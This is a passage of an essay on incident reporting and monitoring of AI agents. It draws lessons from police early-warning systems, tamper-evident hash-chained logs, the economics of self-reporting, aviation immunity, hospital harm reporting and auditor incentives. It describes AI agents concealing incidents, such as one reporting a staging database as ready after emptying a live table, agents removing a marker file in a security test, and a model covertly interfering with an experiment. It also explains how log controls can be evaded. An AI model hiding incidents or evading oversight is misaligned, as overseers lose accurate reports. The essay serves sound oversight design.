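All of these checks require an intact log. A police officer can defeat a video audit by leaving the camera off, and an AI agent could do something similar if it had permission to edit its log or stop the program that writes it. When agents in the security test by Yang, Lu and colleagues removed the marker file, the researchers still knew the code had run because their monitor was outside the agents' control.

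The most important protection is to run the logging software on a separate machine for which the agent has no password or key. Every tool call should pass through that software before it reaches the tool, so that the agent cannot act without leaving an entry. A log that the agent's own machine sends out afterwards is weaker, because an agent that controls the machine could stop it from sending the log.

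The log can then go into append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted until a set date. This protects against concealment and also against accidents, such as an agent erasing the record of its own mistake while clearing a full disk.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change in the text produces a completely different string. The software calculates a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

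Hash of entry *i* = H(entry *i*, hash of entry *i* − 1)

If someone later changes the entry for 14:07 from "Deleted 48,210 rows" to "Deleted 210 rows", its hash no longer matches. If they replace that hash too, the one for 14:09 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor can recalculate the whole chain in moments and find the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry, then recalculate every hash so that the chain looks intact. To prevent this, the software has to regularly send the latest hash somewhere that neither the agent nor its operators can alter, such as an outside auditor's computer. Each hash sent protects every entry before it. Entries written since the last one was sent can still be altered undetected, so sending a hash every minute leaves far fewer entries exposed than sending one a day.

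The chain also doesn't detect entries deleted from the end of the log, because the remaining entries are still consistent. Comparing the log with the outside copy reveals the deletion if the copy was made after the missing entries were written. The software can also number the entries and write a closing entry when each session ends, so that a log with no closing entry is easy to notice.

A hash chain can prove that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it, but the software may have recorded the wrong thing or missed a tool altogether. If engineers connect a new payment tool without routing it through the logger, the log will omit every purchase made with that tool, and checking the hash chain won't reveal the gap.

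The company's staff may also have a motive to change a log, for example if it would embarrass the company in court. That is a reason to keep the outside copies with someone who doesn't work for the company.

### What no log shows

An agent's log contains what the agent sent to its tools and what came back, but it often omits the consequences. The log of the deleted table, for example, doesn't include the failed sign-ins. If the agent had ordered 500 laptops instead of 50, the log would show that the shop had accepted the order, but not whether it had sent the laptops.

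The result a tool returns can also be wrong. An email service may return "sent" for a message that never arrives, and a backup tool may report success after saving an empty file. If the agent's report repeats such a result, it matches the log even though both are wrong. The auditor would call the report accurate, which is fair to the agent but doesn't help a customer whose message never arrived.

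For these effects, the company needs records from the systems that the agent acted on. A bank statement can confirm purchases, and the database's record of changes can show what a script changed when the agent's log lists only the script's file name. An auditor can start from those records and check whether any agent reported each unexplained payment or lost row. This catches omissions that the agent's log cannot reveal, because the bank records a payment even if the company's logger was not working.

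Outside records are slower and less complete. A bank statement may take days to arrive, and another company will rarely hand over its server logs to help audit someone else's agent. If an agent messages a stranger, there may be no record of the effect unless the stranger complains. A company can make such complaints more likely by having its agents identify themselves in their messages and include an address where a person will read replies.

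## Early-warning systems built on filed reports

An organisation that collects many reports can also look for patterns across them. Early-warning systems, which police departments now usually call early intervention systems, search officers' records for patterns and flag some officers for attention, ideally before they do serious harm. The idea gained ground after 1991, when an inquiry into the Los Angeles police identified 44 "problem officers" whose complaint totals were already in the department's files. By 2016, about 69% of local departments with 100 or more officers had such a system, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's evidence review, *Early Intervention Systems* (2021).

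A company could pool its agents' incident reports in the same way. But police departments have found it much easier to build these systems than to change anyone's behaviour with them.

### From indicator to follow-up

A police early-warning system tracks indicators such as use-of-force reports, complaints from the public, lawsuits and car crashes. Most departments flag officers who reach a set threshold. In a national survey in 1998–99, the most common threshold was three complaints or three use-of-force reports within a year (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2018, *Police Early Intervention Systems*). Some departments compare officers with colleagues on similar duties, or divide an officer's use-of-force reports by the number of arrests. Others use a statistical model to combine many indicators into one risk score.

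A supervisor or committee reviews each flag, because a flag does not prove misconduct. If the reviewers see a problem, the officer gets coaching, training or counselling, which departments do not count as discipline. Someone should then check whether the officer has improved.

Many flags lead to no action after review. Denver's officers reached the city's thresholds 232 times in almost three years from 2009. The review board took no action in 118 of those cases and required a formal improvement plan in two. In Los Angeles, supervisors closed 70% of 748 flags from a four-month period without action. Crude thresholds could explain this, because they flag many officers who are doing nothing wrong. But Worden and colleagues also warn that supervisors may protect an officer who does have a problem, and the totals would look the same in either case. Gullion and Ingram (2024) found in *A Mixed-Methods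 Study of Early Intervention System Policy, Supervisory Review Practices* that how well supervisors in a large south-western department followed the review policy depended partly on who the officer and the supervisor were.

### Complaints that would have fallen anyway

The earliest evaluation was encouraging. *Responding to the Problem Police Officer* (Walker, Alpert and Kenney, 2000), funded by the US Justice Department, compared flagged officers' records before and after the intervention in three departments. Yearly complaints per officer fell from 1.95 to 0.65 in Minneapolis and from 1.66 to 0.63 in New Orleans. In Miami-Dade, the number of flagged officers with no force reports rose from one of 28 to 14.

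Complaints fell by 67% and 62%, but chance alone can produce a fall that large. Suppose 1,000 officers are alike, and each receives an average of one complaint a year. In any year, about 80 of them will receive three or more, and those 80 will average 3.3. The next year they will average one again. If the department had sent all 80 to a class, their complaints would have fallen by 70% even if the class had taught them nothing.

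Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real officers differ, and some draw complaints year after year, so chance would produce a smaller fall among real officers than in this example. Nobody can say how much smaller without a comparison group.

The evidence had other problems. Officers tend to draw fewer complaints as they gain experience, and all three departments were tightening accountability at the time. In New Orleans, 74 officers had been through the programme, but the analysis covered only the 27 who had four full years of data and had not resigned or been dismissed. This excluded some of the officers for whom the programme is most likely to have failed. Walker and colleagues urged caution, partly because they had no data on whether flagged officers had started doing less police work.

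The Miami-Dade result has a further weakness, because officers write their own force reports. An officer who learns that these reports led to the flag can lower the count by using less force or by reporting less of it, and the before-and-after figures cannot show which happened.

*Intervention With Problem Officers* (Worden, Kim and colleagues, 2013) used a comparison group, pairing each of 118 officers whom a large north-eastern department had chosen for a four-day class with an officer of the same sex, race, academy class and complaint history who had not been chosen. Complaints and use of force fell by about the same amount in both groups. The trained officers made fewer arrests than the others, so the class may have made them less active without making them better officers.

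A randomised trial in Seattle is more encouraging. Supervisors talked through a recent incident with officers and asked them to reflect on what they had been thinking. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, recorded use of force fell by between 15% and 50% compared with officers who had no such meeting, and arrests fell by 12% to 25%. Complaints did not change detectably. Coaching may work, at least for a while, but the trial did not test an early-warning system. The researchers chose officers by a score based on the crime level of their beat, sick days, second jobs and overtime.

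### How well records predict misconduct

Even good coaching helps little if the system selects the wrong officers for it. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the police flagged officers by thresholds such as three uses of force within 90 days. The same threshold applied to an officer on the midnight shift in a high-crime area and one who patrolled the business district in the morning. In *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, Carton, Helsby and colleagues tested a replacement in 2016. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and trained it on 432 features of officers, their work and their neighbourhoods. The aim was to predict which officers would have an "adverse event" in the next year, meaning a complaint that investigators upheld, unjustified force, or a preventable crash or injury.

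| | Old thresholds | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged, out of 1,509 | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged officers who had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
| Expected number if flags were random | 37 | 26 |
| Officers with an adverse event but no flag | 40 | 35 |

The old early-warning system flagged 44% of the officers and did barely better than choosing officers at random. The new one was clearly better, mainly because it flagged fewer officers. Even so, nine out of ten officers it flagged had no adverse event that year.

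*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) is the largest study of this question. It used records of all 12,000 to 13,000 Chicago police officers from 2010 to 2018 to train a model to predict which officers would have an upheld complaint of on-duty misconduct, such as excessive force or a wrongful arrest, over the next two years. The 5% of officers the model ranked as riskiest, about 632 people, included 22% of those who went on to have one. That is more than four times what random choice would achieve, but a system that flagged only those officers would have missed the other 78%.

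It also limits how much a department can prevent. Stoddard and colleagues assumed that training would cut misconduct by 20%, based on an earlier experiment in which training reduced use of force by about that much. If the flagged officers account for 22% of misconduct, training them would prevent about 4% of the total (0.20 × 0.22). The training could still be worth the money. They estimated that ranking officers by past complaints and training the top 2% would save Chicago about $550,000 a year more than training officers at random, and that the ranking would cost about $500,000 to set up. That estimate depends on the assumed 20%, though, and it only compares the savings with those from random training, so it does not show that the training pays for itself.

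Only 3% of on-duty complaints in Chicago were upheld, so some of the flagged officers with clean records probably committed misconduct that nobody proved. The model may be more accurate than it looks, or it may be good at predicting which officers get caught.

The most recent evaluation, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026), is the least encouraging. Katz, Cheon and colleagues examined the Phoenix police system using data on more than 2,000 officers from 2016 to 2020. None of the system's indicators and thresholds had predictive validity above 4%, which they describe as low. They also compared the trend in problem behaviour before and after the system began and found no significant drop. Their analysis covered officers across the department, not only those who had just had a bad year, so regression to the mean is much less of a concern than in the early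 studies.

### New York's flagged officers

New York's programme has better indicators than most. In 2020, a federal court ordered the police department to review officers after events such as a judge throwing out evidence from an unlawful stop, a judge finding an officer's testimony not credible, or prosecutors declining three of an officer's cases within a year for certain reasons. An officer cannot avoid these indicators by leaving a form blank. A committee reviews each officer and chooses a response, and the NYPD's *Early Intervention Program Summary* (2026) describes the aim as mentoring and coaching, not punishment.

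In October 2025 the court's monitor reported on whether this had worked. *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2025) covers 18 officers who had met thresholds related to stops and frisks and whom the committee had reviewed in late 2023 and early 2024. The committee had sent 12 of them for more training on stops, assigned mentors to six, and chosen no measures for four. Some officers received more than one measure. The monitor's team then watched 1,496 of the officers' body-camera videos from the following months.

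The eight officers from 2023 failed to report at least 18 of 42 stops (43%), and the ten from 2024 failed to report 26 of 43 (60%). The monitor's reweighted citywide estimate for 2024 was about 18%. Between October 2023 and January 2024, one officer completed three courses on stops. In the first three months of 2024, he made five stops that required a report and filed no reports.

Denerstein concludes that the interventions did not affect the officers' behaviour. The audit cannot quite establish that, because the team did not measure how often the same officers failed to file beforehand, and they may have been even worse. But after the department had supposedly dealt with them, they were still failing to report about half of their stops.

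The monitor attributed the programme's failure mainly to poor follow-up, not poor prediction. Commanding officers often recommended no intervention and defended the officer as "an active cop". Committee meetings rushed through more than 20 officers with little discussion. When the committee ordered a measure, such as a 30-day review of an officer's videos, nobody had to report who had watched them or what they had found. Because the department never checked whether officers improved, it could not learn which measures worked. One officer had nine complaints in 2023, five of them about stops, frisks or searches, yet neither the commanding officer nor the department's standards division recommended anything. The monitor later found that ten of that officer's stops had no report.

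Since May 2025 the committee has met monthly to discuss five to ten officers at each meeting. It assigns a named supervisor to each officer and reviews the case after six months. These changes address the right faults, but they are too recent for the 2025 audit to have tested them.

Another New York effort quickly improved audit results. In south Brooklyn, senior leaders called in local commanders three times within about three months to explain audits of their officers' videos. Auditors found a possible missing report or consent form in 23 of 200 videos at first, then in 17 of 180, and finally in two of 175. Between the last two meetings, the borough enlarged its own checking team and reviewed 1,091 videos. Reviewers found 105 encounters for which officers had not written a stop report at the time, about half through the borough's reviews and half through those of its local commands. Officers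 were therefore still failing to file, and the final audit improved at least partly because these reviewers had found missing reports before the auditors did. This helps anyone who relies on the records, but it took constant checking.

### How missing reports distort the flags

A threshold on filed reports treats an officer who reports less like an officer who does less. Suppose a system flags anyone who files three or more force reports in a quarter. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, the number in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution. If each incident also has the same chance of being reported, so does the number of reports, with a mean of

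*m* = average number of incidents × reporting rate

and the chance of a flag is

1 − *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2)

| Average incidents a quarter | Share reported | Average reports | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 76% |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 32% |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 8% |

An officer who files every report therefore has a 76% chance of being flagged, while one who uses force equally often but files only half the reports has a 32% chance. An officer who uses force twice as often as the honest one but reports only a quarter of it also has a 32% chance. The system is more likely to send the honest officer for coaching than the one who uses force most, and anyone in the department who works this out has a good reason to file less.

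The distortion in flagging is smaller over a full year, because the officer who reports half has a 79% chance of being flagged in at least one of the four quarters. But a department that can coach only its highest-ranked officers will keep choosing the honest officer over the one who underreports.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. With a threshold of two reports, the chance of a flag rises to 59% for the officer who reports half, but it also rises to 91% for the officer who reports everything. Estimating the department's overall reporting rate by audit and scaling up everyone's count doesn't help either, because the officers stay in the same order. The department would need a separate rate for each officer, which takes a lot of checking. New York's monitor had to watch 1,496 videos to find 85 stops by 18 officers, an average of fewer than five per officer.

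Carton and colleagues recognise that officers can stay under a visible threshold by not reporting what they did, but argue that a model with hundreds of features is too complicated to game easily. The complexity does hinder an officer who wants to stay just below a known limit, but even an officer who doesn't understand the model can guess that filing fewer force reports will probably lower their score. The model also learns from past records, and Carton and colleagues acknowledge that some officers may not have recorded events faithfully, although Charlotte punishes those who fail to report.

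Data from Chicago provide a rare measurement of how poor records affect a model. From 2017, investigators there upheld a larger share of complaints, probably because of new body cameras and an overhaul of the complaints agency. Stoddard and colleagues trained one model on the older records and another on the newer ones, then had each flag 247 officers from 2017. The two models agreed on only 66. About 12% of the officers flagged by the older-records model went on to have an upheld complaint, compared with about 23% for the newer-records model and 3% for the whole department. Poor records roughly halved the accuracy of the flags, though flagged officers still had upheld complaints at about four times the rate for the whole department. The older records were poor because investigators failed to uphold complaints, not because officers failed to file reports, but the data used to train a model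 don't show why an event is missing.

### Records that someone else writes

The obvious remedy is to rely more on indicators that the officer does not supply. Most of these indicators have a counterpart for AI agents.

| Police indicator | Who creates it | Agent counterpart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force report | The officer | Incident report | Whatever the author leaves out |
| Complaint | A member of the public | Complaint from a user or stranger | Harm that nobody notices or complains about |
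| Lawsuit | The injured person | Claim for a refund or damages | Small harms, and recent ones |
| Ruling against an officer's evidence | A judge | A reviewer's decision to undo the agent's work | Cases that never reach a judge or reviewer |
| Sampled video | An auditor | Sampled log | Events outside the sample or the recording |

A department loses little predictive power by ranking officers only by their number of complaints in the past two years. When Stoddard and colleagues did this, the top 5% of officers included 16% of those with later misconduct, compared with 22% for the full model. Complaints that investigators had not upheld mattered a lot. Models that used only complaint records found 16% of these officers when given all complaints, but 9% when given only the upheld ones.

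*Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (2024), a summary of the Chicago research, advises departments to "focus on patterns, not events", because many minor complaints predict trouble better than a single serious one. This is also a reason to keep agents' minor incidents as one-line entries. Using unproven complaints against a person may be unfair, since some are false. This matters less with an agent, provided the company investigates before it acts.

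An officer's own reports are still useful when a department compares them with other records. An officer with six complaints about rough handling and no force reports deserves a closer look than one with six complaints and ten force reports, but a simple threshold on force reports would flag only the second. Automatically matching an agent's forms against its log serves the same purpose as comparing an officer's reports with complaints.

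### Pooling reports across copies

Early-warning systems for police flag individual officers. Because copies of an AI agent share the same tendencies, a system for agents should instead flag a model version in a given use, meaning all copies of that version that have the same instructions and tools and do the same kind of work.

How a model is used matters as much as which model it is. Suppose a model runs 100,000 sessions a day and fails in 5% of the 200 sessions that involve a new payment tool, but almost never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%, which would probably worry nobody. Carton and colleagues found a similar pattern in police data when they tried to predict which dispatches would end in an adverse event. Most of their model's predictive power came from details of the dispatch, such as the type of call and the travel time. Without those details, the model did no better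 than chance, even though it still had the officer's history.

The main advantage of pooling reports is faster detection. Suppose an agent causes a certain kind of incident once in 10,000 sessions, and the system raises a flag after three reports. The average time until a flag depends on how many sessions the pool covers and how many of the incidents the agents report.

| Sessions in the pool | All reported | Half reported | 1% reported |
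|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, 100 a day | 300 days | 600 days | 82 years |
| 200 such customers, 20,000 a day | 1.5 days | 3 days | 150 days |

If an agent emptied a company's customer table, the company would see a single accident. A developer that received reports from 200 companies might see that three agents had connected to a live database in the same week because of a leftover setting. It could then make every copy of the agent check the database name before deleting anything. The developer could spot the pattern from the model version, tool, trigger and cause, so the companies would not need to share customer records.

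If the agents report only half of their incidents, the warning from the larger pool comes just a day and a half later. So an early-warning system for agents can tolerate random omissions much better than one for police officers, who each have only a handful of incidents to count. But it will miss any kind of incident that agents never report, no matter how many sessions it covers.

Underreporting is harder to detect among identical copies of a model than among police officers. If one officer files a single force report on a busy night shift while the others file five each, a supervisor can ask why. Comparing copies of a model won't reveal a gap if they all leave out the same kind of incident.

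Comparing different models by the reports they file can be misleading. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 often interfered with the experiment but told the team, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often interfered covertly. A system that counted the agents' own reports would have flagged Claude and passed Gemini. The company would need to count the replaced files instead.

Identical copies of an agent also break the assumption that incidents are independent. A faulty update to one tool might produce 300 reports in an hour, all with the same cause. An alarm set to go off at three reports would do so at once, which is useful, but the other 297 would add little and could bury an unrelated problem. Grouping reports by cause before counting them would work better.

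### Fewer reports or fewer incidents

After a flag, a company can rewrite the agent's instructions, take away a tool, return to an earlier version or retrain the model. It then has to find out whether the change worked, and regression to the mean applies here too. If the company acts after a version's worst week, the next week will probably be better whatever it did. To separate the effect of the change from this rebound, it can change the agent in a random half of the sessions and compare the number of incidents in the logs of each half. Software companies routinely run such trials, though police departments seldom have.

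If the company retrains the agent to reduce the number of incident reports, it could teach the agent to stop filing them. Suppose the agent loses a point in training for each report it files. After emptying the live table, it would lose a point for filing a full report, but not for ending with "the staging database is ready to use". Training would directly reinforce the silence. It would discourage careless deletions only when the agent reported them, so this effect would weaken as the agent learned to stop filing.

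The same thing can happen without any penalty in training. A company might test ten candidate versions and release the one with the fewest incident reports. If all ten cause about the same number of incidents but report between 40% and 95% of them, the company will probably release the version that reports 40%, without intending to select for underreporting. The early-warning system would then show an improvement at release.

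The company should therefore aim to reduce the number of incidents found in logs and outside records, and score accurate reporting separately. An agent might still learn to do damage through scripts that the software's triggers do not recognise, so the company should keep at least one measure, such as the database's own record of lost rows, out of both training and choosing between versions.

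## Penalties and protections for those who file

People who report their own mistakes provide evidence that can be used against them. Whether filing is worth it depends on how an organisation treats people who report compared with those it catches hiding something.

### When filing pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when people who break a rule will report themselves. Let *s* be the cost of reporting, *p* the chance that an inspector would otherwise discover the violation, and *S* the penalty for concealing it. Concealment costs *p* × *S* on average, so filing pays when

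*s* < *p* × *S*

Suppose that filing costs 1 and discovered concealment costs 5.

| Chance of discovery | Cost of filing | Average cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Conceal |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | No difference |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | File |

The basic model assumes that people know they broke the rule, know *p* and *S*, and care only about the average penalty. It also assumes that inspectors always find the violation. If inspectors notice only half of the violations in front of them, a 0.3 chance of inspection becomes a 0.15 chance of discovery, and concealing a violation again carries a lower average penalty than reporting it. People who dislike risk have an extra reason to file, because filing replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one.

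An organisation can encourage filing by lowering *s*, the penalty for those who report, but this also weakens the deterrent against the violation. Kaplow and Shavell propose setting *s* at or slightly below *p* × *S*, the chance of discovery times the penalty for violators who are caught without reporting. With a 0.3 chance of discovery and a penalty of 5, people who report would face a penalty of just under 1.5. Violators then lose about as much on average as they would without self-reporting, so the deterrent is unchanged, but inspectors no longer have to look for the people who came forward.

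Handling reports also costs money. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, when inspectors examine one person in ten, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a report and its penalty. An AI company would save even less, because it also has to check filed reports for misstatements. It would gain more from early reports, which can make harm easier to limit. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in a footnote, using the example of a toxic spill. A report filed at 14:09, when the agent learned that it had emptied the live table, could have brought in an engineer 22 minutes before the agent tried its own repair.

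In the model, everyone reports if the penalties are set correctly. Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people often don't in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small, people may underestimate the risk of getting caught, or they may not know that they broke a rule. Some also know that they are much less likely than average to get caught. For example, a police department may discover 30% of unreported force overall, but an officer whose camera was off can expect a lower chance of discovery.

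### Weak penalties in New York

The New York police department's internal auditors found 4,458 improper stops, frisks or searches in the year to September 2024. According to Denerstein, eight led to formal command discipline and 110 to a negative note in the officer's personnel record. The rest led to instruction, training or nothing. Of the eight cases of formal discipline, six were for unlawful searches, two for frisks and none for stops. In one busy precinct, an officer was sent for instruction or training 14 times in the year, and a sergeant was told 21 times about failing to spot unlawful actions.

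The auditors drew these cases from stop reports that officers had filed, so the figures show that *s* was low. An officer who documented an unlawful stop had little to fear. That would encourage reporting if officers who filed nothing faced harsher penalties, but those penalties were weak too. In autumn 2024, reviewers found seven stops in south Brooklyn with no report written at the time. Four led only to instruction. The other three involved one sergeant, whom the command retrained and moved to another job. The sergeant kept working with the old team and soon failed to document another stop.

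If *S* is no higher than *s*, filing brings no gain, whatever the chance of discovery. Yet New York officers reported about 82% of their stops in 2024 and 2025, by the monitor's reweighted estimate. Most of them must have filed for reasons outside the model, such as habit or a sense of duty. Whether *S* exceeds *s* matters mainly for officers tempted to hide something.

The department has since become somewhat stricter. In February 2025 the police commissioner announced that repeated or deliberate violations by officers would no longer go unpunished. Auditors judged 305 stops unlawful in the first half of 2025. Denerstein reports that commands issued formal discipline in eight of those cases and negative notes in 21, but took no action in 97. About 10% of unlawful stops therefore led to a sanction, up from 2% in the earlier year.

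Harsher punishment for unlawful stops could make underreporting worse. Because the auditors find these stops in filed reports, harsher punishment raises *s*. This would give officers more reason to leave an unlawful stop unreported, unless the penalty for a missing report rose by much more. If the department discovers one missing report in ten, each extra unit of punishment for a reported stop requires ten extra units for an unreported one.

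#### Executive review in south Brooklyn

In south Brooklyn, as described earlier, audits found far less missing paperwork after repeated executive review. By the third round, the department had removed a precinct commander and two other supervisors from one command and disbanded a specialist team in another. It had also disciplined or reassigned officers who repeatedly failed. These measures pressured the people who could order more checking, which may explain why results improved so quickly.

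The improvement suggests that the penalties worked but doesn't prove it. There was no comparison group, and the department had recalled these commands because they were doing badly, so they were likely to improve somewhat anyway. The borough's extra checking also accounts for some of the improvement.

It is also unclear whether the improvement lasted. Executives recalled the borough a fourth time in January 2026 because its commands were again failing to discipline repeat offenders. Some officers the department had removed from specialist teams had returned to such teams, and the same problems resurfaced. The department could have learned more by choosing at random which boroughs to review first and comparing them with those still waiting.

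### What immunity achieves

US aviation encourages reporting mainly by lowering *s*. Pilots who make a mistake can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before it publishes its findings, and an FAA circular prohibits using these reports for enforcement.

The FAA may still learn about the violation in another way. It can then make a formal finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension under four conditions, set out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, a page for drone operators:

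- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Filing a report doesn't expose the pilot to punishment, and it removes the penalty if the FAA finds out what happened some other way. If the effort of filling in the form counts as 0.01 and the penalty as 5, filing is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is above 0.2%, so the FAA doesn't have to catch many people to give pilots a reason to report.

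The protection is weakest for the worst conduct. NASA passes on reports that fall outside the programme with the reporter's identity attached, so pilots who misjudge the rules could report themselves to the authorities. It can also be unclear whether a violation meets the condition of being inadvertent rather than deliberate, which is the subject of *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, an article a legal adviser wrote for the pilots' association AOPA. Because filing is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how many incidents went unreported.

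An AI company could copy the deadline. For the deleted table, the clock would start at 14:09, when the agent saw the word "production". The company should be more careful about copying the exception for deliberate acts. If only accidents earned protection, agents would learn to describe everything as an accident, and the cause field would become less reliable. The company can't offer anonymity as NASA does, because it needs to know which model version filed the report, but it can promise not to train against the report.

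#### Harm that hospital staff do not recognise

Protecting people who file reports doesn't help when they don't recognise an incident as reportable. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated that incident reports captured only 14% of the harm to a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Administrators said that staff had not seen 61% of the harmful events as reportable. Another 25% were of kinds that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

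If the administrators were right, removing every penalty could have raised the share reported from 14% to at most 39%. They may have been too charitable, since it is more comfortable to say that staff misunderstood a rule than that they were afraid. But in New York too, the best-documented reason for missing force reports was confusion about what counted.

HHS OIG's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), examined patients who left hospital in October 2018. Of 266 harmful events, hospitals captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspector general could not tell what had happened with the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The follow-up again attributed many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm.

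The change from 86% missed to 49% missed, which TechTarget describes as an improvement in reporting, compares two different measures. The 2012 figure covers only incident reports, while the newer one also covers other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at finding harm without their staff being more likely to report it. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* says only that hospitals "may have improved".

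Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than events that caused temporary harm. Of 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to changes. Staff who see nothing happen after most reports have less reason to file another, even if nobody would punish them for filing.

An amnesty won't produce a report from an agent that wrongly believes it is working in staging, or from a nurse who regards an injury as a normal complication, because neither thinks there is an incident to report. A form that opens whenever a live table loses most of its rows would help the agent recognize the incident, and a search of medical records helps the nurse in a similar way.

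### Who pays the checker

Penalties for concealment also depend on checkers reporting what they find. Checkers have their own incentives, and a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that these can matter a lot.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm they choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

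The trial covered 473 factories over two years. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings.

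Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution when the factory was not their customer.

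The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other half, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. The factories had reason to worry about accurate readings, since the regulator had cut off the water or power of about one in ten of them in the year before the trial.

Because the trial introduced all four changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor who relies on the factory for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, even if someone occasionally repeats the readings.

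In an AI company, the team that sells an agent is in the factory's position, so it should not choose or pay whoever checks the agent's reports, even if the checker is a model. A product team that tries five sets of instructions for the checking model and keeps the one that raises the fewest alarms is choosing a lenient auditor, perhaps without realising it. A team that gives the model too little computing power to read the whole log is doing what the factories did when they paid auditors less than an audit costs.

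A central safety group could instead assign checkers at random, give them a fixed budget, and have someone else recheck a fifth of their work. It could also copy the pay formula used in Gujarat, where the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. A company that ranks its checkers this way should count both false alarms and missed incidents as errors, so that one doesn't cancel out the other.

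### Penalties for an AI agent

An agent does not pay fines, but filing a report can still cost it something.

| What is at stake | Possible cost of filing (*s*) | Possible cost of discovered concealment (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | A lower score for any session with a report | A lower score when the log contradicts the agent |
| Permissions | Losing access to live data during an investigation | Losing that access permanently |
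| Continued use | A return to an earlier version | Withdrawal of the model |

Training reward is the most straightforward incentive. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns more reward on average, so it favours filing only if filing loses less reward on average than concealment. This holds even if the model never thinks about the odds of being caught. Suppose filing loses one point, discovered concealment loses five, and the developer checks 10% of sessions. Concealment then loses at most half a point on average, so training will favour it, even if the developer doesn't intend this or know it is happening.

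A developer can set these numbers far more freely than a police chief can. It can plant incidents in training tasks, so it already knows what the agent did and the chance of discovery is 100%. It can also bring *s* close to zero by rewarding the report separately from the task, as OpenAI does with confessions. The agent then gains nothing by hiding a planted incident. But the agent may learn to file only when a task looks like a test, so tasks with planted incidents need to resemble ordinary work.

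A company may have to suspend an agent's permissions for safety reasons, even if this discourages reporting. It can avoid penalising the report itself by basing suspensions on the log of the agent's actions. For example, if every large deletion in a live database leads to a suspension, the agent loses nothing more by reporting one. Suspending agents only for the deletions they report would give an agent trying to finish its task a reason not to file.

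Penalties probably cannot affect a deployed model directly. Its parameters usually don't change between sessions, so it learns nothing from a penalty imposed after a session ends. A penalty can still influence later sessions if the company adds a warning to the model's instructions or uses the case in training.

A prompt can make an AI agent's reporting worse. In a small reproduction of OpenAI's confession research, an order to claim full compliance made honest confessions very rare. There is little evidence on whether warning an agent of a penalty would improve its reporting.

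A company could test whether warnings about penalties make an agent more likely to file by replaying a case in which it deleted a table, telling it in some runs that auditors check 1% of sessions and in others that they check 90%. If the filing rate stays the same, the warnings have no effect. If the rate rises with the chance of discovery, the warnings work, but the agent is taking that chance into account and will probably hide things when it thinks nobody is looking. The best result would be a high filing rate regardless of the audit rate the agent is told.

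Withdrawing a model works even if the threat of withdrawal doesn't affect its behavior, because a different model then does the work. The company just has to withdraw versions for concealing incidents and not for reporting them.

### Companies that prefer not to know

A company has reasons to want few reports from its AI agents, since each one takes time to review, might alarm a customer, and could become evidence in a lawsuit or trigger a legal deadline. When the company decides whether to tell a regulator, it too weighs the consequences of reporting against the risk of being caught, which may be low because the company holds the logs.

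Hospitals do not always report the harm they record, even when rules require it. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals captured 94 harmful events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to outside authorities. They reported only five, though some hospitals may have misunderstood the rules.

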